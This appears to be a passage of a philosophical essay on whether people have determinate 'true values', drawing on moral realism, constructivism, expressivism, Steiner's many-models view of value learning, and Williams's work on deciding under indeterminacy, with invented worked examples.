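Redundancy is also likely to fail when Ann is in conflict with herself. Her eating when she is tired suggests she cares most about sweetness, but her Monday resolutions suggest she cares most about her health. Neither set of observations alone is enough to work out a variable that ranks sweetness against health. Each set might have its own natural latent, and the mathematics gives neither precedence.

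## What realists and anti-realists make of the choice of level

Moral realists and anti-realists mainly disagree about whether anything is good or bad independently of what people think. Whether Ann cares more about sweetness or about her health is a different question, and either side could think that it has a correct answer or that it has none.

### Realism about goodness and realism about people

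Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) defines moral realism as the view that moral statements are true or false, that their truth is largely independent of our moral opinions, and that ordinary moral reasoning is often a reliable way of discovering it. Someone could accept or reject all of this and still take either view of Ann's values.

The philosopher Catherine Wilson describes an Enquirer who tries to imagine that nothing is good or bad. The Enquirer finds no good or evil among particles and forces, or in biology, since to a biologist a crocodile eating a young antelope is just something that happens. But she still has preferences, such as not liking her scrambled eggs too runny, and emotional reactions, such as contempt for people who cheat in exams. She thinks she can describe these in purely factual terms. So there could be facts about what she values even if nothing were valuable.

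Someone could also hold the reverse combination, believing that friendship is good whatever anyone thinks of it but that no fact settles whether Ann values her friends more than her work.

Physicists and chemists never mention Ann's values, but that doesn't show that the values aren't real. Wilson's Enquirer notices that these scientists don't mention stoplights either, and yet it is true that stoplights are red. She suggests that there are several kinds of reality, and that particles have one kind and stones and bones another. The prevailing rate of interest also exists, although it depends wholly on human practices. Ann's values could be real in some such way.

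Disagreement worries the Enquirer more. Nearly everybody agrees that snow is white, but people disagree about whether broccoli tastes good, so she doubts that the good taste is really in the broccoli. By this test, "Ann values her health" does fairly well, because most people who know her would agree, but "Ann values her health more than biscuits" does worse, because fewer would.

### What a realist would have to detect

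If moral truth is independent of human attitudes, its simplest description could be at any level. G. E. Moore thought it had no such description. According to *The Many Moral Realisms* (2014), he held that some moral terms are simple and unanalysable, and that anyone who tries to define them commits what he called the naturalistic fallacy. On this view, psychological and chemical definitions of goodness both fail.

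Boyd agrees that there is no such definition, but he still thinks goodness is probably a physical property. He denies that it must therefore have a definition in physical terms. So a realist can believe that everything is physical without expecting physics or chemistry to provide the right terms for describing values.

A realist also needs some reason to think people could find out which level is right. Boyd accepts several conditions of this kind. Moral reasoning must have begun with beliefs that were approximately true in the relevant respects, something must play the part that observation plays in science, and goodness must have some influence on how people use the word "good". He doesn't require the early beliefs to be very accurate, since seventeenth-century physicists made progress with a theory of matter that was far from the truth.

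These conditions are a problem for the view that a person's true values are whatever produces a dopamine signal. The signal influences what people pursue, and therefore what others say those people value. But when the retired teacher's wife learned that his tablets could cause gambling, she became less willing to count gambling among his values, although his brain responded to it just as before. If the dopamine theory were true, learning a relevant fact would have made her judgement worse. That could happen, but someone who thinks it happens regularly has little reason to trust any method of finding out what people value, including the reasoning that led them to the dopamine theory.

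### Clusters and explanations

Boyd's own account of goodness uses the idea of a homeostatic property cluster, a group of properties that tend to occur together because they support one another or because some mechanism maintains them all. His example is health. Sleeping well, digesting food and recovering quickly from infections usually go together, but a person can lack one of them and still be healthy.

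He proposes that human goods form a cluster as well. They satisfy medical needs, psychological needs such as love and friendship, and social needs such as cooperation. In moderation they support one another, and he thinks mutual respect and political democracy probably help hold them together. An action or policy is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or the mechanisms that sustain them. Describing such a cluster requires medicine, psychology and political science, so goodness is not found at any single level.

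Boyd described goodness as a cluster of things that support one another, and the idea also suits valuing. Someone who values singing usually wants to sing, enjoys it, is glad that she wants to, and thinks it worthwhile. Each of these encourages the others, which would explain why the strength, endorsement, judgement and idealised accounts of valuing agree about most cases. They disagree about an addict, who wants the drug but lacks some of the other attitudes.

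When the properties in a cluster don't all occur together, Boyd expects that there will sometimes be no answer to whether the word applies, even given all the facts and true theories. New species develop through populations intermediate between the old species and the new one, and drawing a sharp line through these populations would obscure how evolution works. Similarly, a definition on which Frankfurt's unwilling addict clearly valued the drug would obscure how much he differs from the willing addict. Boyd thinks the precise way to treat a borderline case is to describe how it resembles typical cases and how it differs from them. So a realist about valuing might well deny that Ann has a complete set of true values.

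Researchers sometimes have to classify cases that their theory doesn't settle. Boyd imagines a statistical study of medical practices in which researchers must decide which patients are healthier even where medical theory gives no answer. He says they would try to choose a rule that didn't favour any particular finding. A neurologist counting how many of her patients "value" gambling would need a similar rule for the doubtful cases, and she would choose it for its fairness rather than discover it in the patients.

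Peter Railton also uses explanation to settle the question. In *Moral realism*, Railton (1986) argues that facts about what is valuable can help cause people's beliefs and actions and also serve as standards for judging them. According to Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Railton holds that natural facts, independent of anyone's opinion, constitute what is good for a person. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie wants milk but needs clear fluids. If clear fluids are good for Lonnie, that helps explain why he feels better after drinking them.

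The right level then depends on what needs explaining. Physiology explains Lonnie's recovery. Ann's concern for her health explains why she gets off the bus two stops early, and her blood sugar may explain why she craves a biscuit at four o'clock. This is sensible science, and it gives chemistry a role without making it the only level that matters. But it gives a single answer about Ann's values only if we have already decided which parts of her behaviour they are supposed to explain.

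The philosopher Sharon Street has objected to realists that other communities could have used "good" for other properties, and that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would show whose use was better. Timothy Williamson replies that both communities might still be stating mind-independent truths. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* agrees with him and points out that Boyd said something similar in 1988. This reply seems right, but a person deciding what to do still needs to know which community's use of "good" to follow, and Street has a different theory of where to look for the answer.

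### The agent's own standpoint

Street (2010), a constructivist, argues in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* for characterising constructivism by the practical standpoint, roughly the point of view of somebody who already values things. On her view, a claim about what a person has reason to do is true if it follows from within that person's standpoint. If Ann values her health above everything else and a daily biscuit would damage it, it follows from her standpoint that she has reason to refuse the biscuit, even if she hasn't noticed.

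Constructivism gives the psychological level a special authority because molecules and muscles don't have a standpoint. It also explains why learning chemistry can matter to Ann. If she learns what sugar does to her arteries, she may see that her own values require something she hadn't realised.

Schwartz and Velasco (2019) object that it is unclear whose standpoint Street means. Their example is the claim that a certain woman has reason to buy a calculator, which they argue follows neither from her own practical point of view nor from that of agents in general. Kantian constructivists do appeal to agents in general, holding that reasons to be moral come from our nature as rational agents and not from our interests or desires (*Constructivism in Metaethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A Kantian might therefore be able to show that Ann ought to value honesty, but this wouldn't show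 that she does.

Street's version of constructivism stays closer to Ann but takes her values as its starting point. To work out what follows from the retired teacher's standpoint, we first have to decide whether his passion for gambling is part of it or interferes with it, and the four accounts of valuing differ on that. So constructivism gives a good reason to look at the psychological level, but it doesn't determine which of the candidates there is right.

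### Endorsing and eliminating

Expressivists hold that someone who calls a thing good is expressing an attitude towards it, such as approval, not reporting a fact. An expressivist can treat "true values" the same way. On this view, when the teacher's wife says that gambling isn't one of his true values, she is siding with the part of him that cares about the grandchildren. The experiments in which liberals and conservatives found different true selves in the same man are roughly what one would expect if this were correct. Choosing a level would then mean deciding which facts about people to respect, and there would be nothing to discover about which choice was right.

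But people also use "values" to explain and predict behaviour. Railton (1992), in *Nonfactualism about normative discourse*, objects that Allan Gibbard's expressivism splits every concept that has both explanatory and normative uses, such as "good", "meaning" and "reason for action". An expressivist about "values" would have to say that the wife reports a fact when she predicts that her husband will stop gambling, but expresses an attitude when she says that he doesn't truly value gambling. This seems tolerable for "true values", but harder to accept for the plain statement that Ann values her health. That statement explains where she gets off the bus and gives her sister a reason to help her, apparently with the same meaning in both uses.

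Eliminativists would give up the psychological vocabulary. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), Paul Churchland argues that our common-sense conception of the mind is a radically false theory, and he expects a completed neuroscience to displace it rather than smoothly reduce it. A reduction would identify Ann's desire for a biscuit with a brain state. If neuroscientists displaced the concept of desire instead, nothing in the brain would correspond to her desire, just as nothing in modern medicine corresponds to an excess of black bile. If Churchland is right, Ann has no values at any level, chemical or psychological, in the current sense of the word.

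Even so, he doesn't expect people to stop caring how they ought to live. *PHL471*, a set of lecture notes on his work, quotes him as saying that neuroscience will reconstitute our normative concerns at a "more revealing level of understanding". Nobody can yet say what the reconstituted concerns would be. Neuroscientists who study wanting, liking and choice still use the everyday concepts to decide what to look for, which counts somewhat against the prediction that they will find those concepts useless.

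### Many models of one person

Charlie Steiner's view of what people value doesn't depend on any of these theories of morality. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, he calls it "almost aggressively third-person". People can tell stories about what they value, but an observer should give a story weight only when impersonal facts about the person support it. Several stories may fit the facts, and Steiner regards them all as acceptable models of one physical system rather than rival guesses about a hidden truth.

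Researchers who worry about Goodhart's law usually imagine comparing a machine's estimate of a person's values with her true values, which Steiner calls Absolute Goodhart. He prefers Relative Goodhart, in which one can only compare inferred values with other inferred values, especially those that seem obvious when people reason in words. A machine then goes wrong when its model of a person's values leads to outcomes that are bad according to other reasonable models of her values. He considers this more hopeful because people can inspect all the models, which they could never do with true values.

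People already use more than one model of themselves. When Steiner says he likes dancing, he has in mind a day made up of activities such as dancing, playing computer games and taking the bus. When he says he likes the taste of sugar, he has in mind sensations that last a few seconds. He doesn't think either model is the true one, but he finds it obvious that he shouldn't give up dancing to stay at home and eat sugar.

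Steiner uses meta-preferences to settle such conflicts. These include people's preferences about which of their desires to act on and how others should model them. Steiner doesn't want anyone to model him in the finest possible detail, because an observer who did so might conclude that he wants whatever he does, or that he wants to follow the laws of physics. If Ann feels the same way, an observer should describe her in psychological terms because that is how she wants to be understood. The observer doesn't have to show that her true values exist at that level.

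One reader suggested dropping the word "model" and saying that people have lots of preferences, which sometimes conflict. Steiner was happy with the rephrasing, but he pointed out that people with quite different worldviews would use the same words. His agreement narrows the dispute, because a believer in true values could also accept that Ann has thousands of preferences and that many of them conflict. They would still disagree about whether some fact makes one list of her preferences correct.

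### Going round in a circle

An observer needs a model of Ann to learn her meta-preferences, but is supposed to use those meta-preferences to choose the model. Steiner acknowledges that this is self-referential but thinks it is acceptable.

Suppose one observer starts with a model in which Ann's remarks about herself are sincere and mostly accurate. She says that people should judge her by her resolutions and not by what she does on tired afternoons, so the observer does this and keeps the model. Another observer starts with a model in which her remarks are habits that win her friends' approval. He hears the same words, concludes that they are no evidence of how she wants to be understood, and keeps his model too. Both have followed the procedure, and they still disagree about what she values.

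Steiner recognises that the conclusions a machine reaches will depend on its starting point. He thinks some of this is unavoidable, since even deciding to learn the values of humans rather than those of evolution means choosing a starting point. He also thinks people may reasonably want a machine to think about them in a particular way without a deep justification for it.

Boyd defends a similar circle in science. Physicists use their theories to design instruments and then use the instruments to correct the theories. He thinks this leads towards the truth only because the theories were already approximately true in the right respects. Steiner can't give the same defence, because he doesn't believe there are true values for a starting model to approximate. He can say that nearly everybody would object to the second observer's way of treating Ann. That is a good enough reason for an engineer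 who wants to treat people in ways they would accept, but Steiner's view doesn't provide enough to show that the second observer is mistaken about Ann.

### What "bad" would mean

In the discussion of Steiner's 2019 essay, a critic made a related objection with an imagined conversation. A sceptic says that humans don't want things, so it would be bad to build a machine that assumes they do. The sceptic then defines a bad outcome as one that doesn't lead to what the people involved collectively want, but has no answer when asked what "want" means.

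Steiner rewrote the sceptic's part. His sceptic agrees that people want things in the ordinary sense, meaning that describing them as wanting things helps predict what they do. The sceptic denies only that each person's physical state translates into a single privileged set of wants. "Bad" can then refer to what he wants in this ordinary sense, according to the model of himself he is using at the time. The questioner replies that a machine could find that model and treat its contents as what the sceptic really wants. The sceptic answers that he uses several vague models, so the result wouldn't be unique.

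The questioner also argues that the sceptic will eventually have to choose, as passengers do where Alexander's rail lines divide, and that whatever he chooses will be what he really wanted. Steiner's sceptic replies that "Whatever I do is what I wanted to do" doesn't help someone who is still deciding. This is a good reply, and it applies equally to the economist's definition of preference as choice.

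The critic then largely agreed that nobody could read a person's wants directly from her physical state without much more psychology or philosophy. But he thought Steiner's difficulties might be manageable. If wants change over time, a machine can go by what a person wants now. If a person uses several models of herself, some may be better than others, and her brain must have some way of weighing them. Perhaps an algorithm could replace this weighing. If it couldn't, the critic thought the most urgent task might be to find out what the brain was doing and form a moral opinion about it.

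The original objection works against someone who says that nobody wants anything and has no other account of "bad", but not against Steiner, who accepts ordinary wants, or a moral realist, who can call an outcome bad whatever anybody wants. Steiner's answer has a drawback, though. If "bad" depends on wants, and reasonable models of people's wants disagree about some outcome, there may be no fact about whether that outcome is bad. He can still say that building a machine that turned everyone into a sugar addict would be bad, since nearly all the models agree about that.

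### Not knowing and there being nothing to know

This dispute can affect what someone should do. Suppose that you are trying to decide whom to vote for, and can't remember whether you promised your vote to Mary at a party. You could ask the other guests. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, compares this with a case in which you remember every word, but the words were ambiguous and you were too drunk to make a clear promise and not drunk enough to be clearly incapable of one. In that case there is nothing more to find out. (Some philosophers, known as epistemicists, think that there is always a hidden fact about whether such words were a promise. For them, the second case is just another kind of ignorance.)

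Williams (2014) gives a more elaborate example in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*. A man called Alpha is about to enter a machine, the Cabinet, and a man called Omega will emerge from it. No fact settles whether they are the same man. A broker offers to pay Omega thousands of dollars if Alpha gives up about a hundred now. Alpha cares only about himself, and would otherwise spend the hundred dollars on a last few nights of partying.

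| Alpha's choice | Value if he is Omega | Value if he is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If the machine gave Alpha a 50 per cent chance of surviving, investing would be worth 0 on average and refusing −40, so he should invest. But when there is no fact about whether he survives, it is unclear that he should take an average. A more cautious rule, which Williams attributes in a rough form to the philosopher Isaac Levi, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Under that rule, Alpha should refuse, because the worst result of refusing is −90 and the worst result of investing is −100.

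The retired teacher's wife could face the same difficulty in deciding whether he should keep control of their savings or she should manage them and give him an allowance. Each row of the invented table below scores the two options by how well they serve his values, according to one model of those values.

| Model of what he values most | He keeps control | She gives him an allowance |
|---|---|---|
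| Gambling, which he desires most strongly | 9 | 2 |
| Running his own life, which he wants to want | 9 | 3 |
| Providing for his grandchildren, which he judges most worthwhile | −6 | 4 |
| **Average** | **4** | **3** |
| **Worst score** | **−6** | **2** |

If she thinks one of the models is true and all three are equally likely, and she averages over them, she should let him keep control. If she thinks no fact makes one of them true, and she follows the cautious rule, she should give him an allowance.

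Steiner makes the same connection. He says that if one model of a person were correct and we merely didn't know which, we should update our beliefs on the evidence and average the models. He recommends caution because he thinks no model is correct. In his meal example, nine models rate the meal at 2 and one rates it at 1,000. The average is 101.8, so someone who averaged them would order the meal.

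The difference also affects whether more evidence is worth looking for. If the wife is uncertain about a hidden fact, a conversation with the neurologist might raise the probability of the grandchildren model from a third to a half. With the other two models at a quarter each, control would then average 1.5 and an allowance 3.25, so she should change her mind. If there is no hidden fact, the neurologist can still tell her what to expect, but not which model is true.

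Both rules assume that a 9 in one model means as much as a 9 in another. If the scores in the grandchildren row were twice as large, control would average 2 and an allowance about 4.3, and averaging would pick the same option as caution. Steiner lists comparing preferences across models among the problems he hasn't solved.

### Whether indeterminacy requires caution

In his 2014 paper, Williams develops an alternative to the cautious rule. On this view, an option is permissible if it is best on at least one acceptable way of settling the indeterminate question. Two of the wife's models rank leaving her husband in control as best, and the third ranks an allowance as best, so she may do either. Williams adds that she should choose at random, giving each option a probability proportional to the number of ways of settling the question that favour it. If the three models count equally, she would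 leave her husband in control with a probability of two thirds. So even if there is no fact about what her husband values, it doesn't follow that she should be cautious.

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams argues that somebody in this position has to make a judgement call and then stick to it. If the wife pays a lawyer in March to set up the allowance and again in April to cancel it, the couple have only lost the two fees, and he is worse off according to every model. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss objects to Williams's theory and proposes alternatives, as part of defending the view that there are no essentially diachronic norms of rationality, meaning rules that irreducibly govern how a person's attitudes at different times should fit together. On this view, the March decision can't bind the wife in April merely because she made it.

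Williams also explains why such decisions are uncomfortable. The wife could just as easily have decided the other way, so even if she thinks she chose correctly, she has to admit that the way she decided was unreliable. He thinks a moral person avoids relying on judgement calls when she can. For example, someone who has promised to bring a blue object should bring a clearly blue spoon rather than a greenish-blue fork.

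The conflict within Ann might itself be a case of indeterminacy. Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, argues that choosing between conflicting values is a form of choosing under indeterminacy. The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a reason to doubt that such conflicts are ordinary uncertainty. If two charities seemed equally good on average, adding a penny to one donation should settle the matter, but people torn between helping the homeless and supporting the arts remain torn. Ann would probably remain torn too if somebody offered her a slightly larger biscuit. This is only weak evidence of indeterminacy, because a person may also be too unsure of the relevant probabilities for a penny to make a difference, and Chang doesn't think that such conflicts are indeterminate.

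In practice, the wife would probably look for a compromise, such as putting the grandchildren's money in a separate account and leaving the rest to her husband. Suppose this scores 7, 7 and 3 on the three models. Its average is about 5.7 and its worst score is 3, so it beats both other options whether she averages or goes by the worst case, and she doesn't have to decide whether there is a hidden fact about what he values. But it isn't the best option on any single model, so on Williams's 2014 view it would be impermissible. That seems a strong reason to doubt his rule in this kind of case, since most people would think the separate account was the obvious thing to try.
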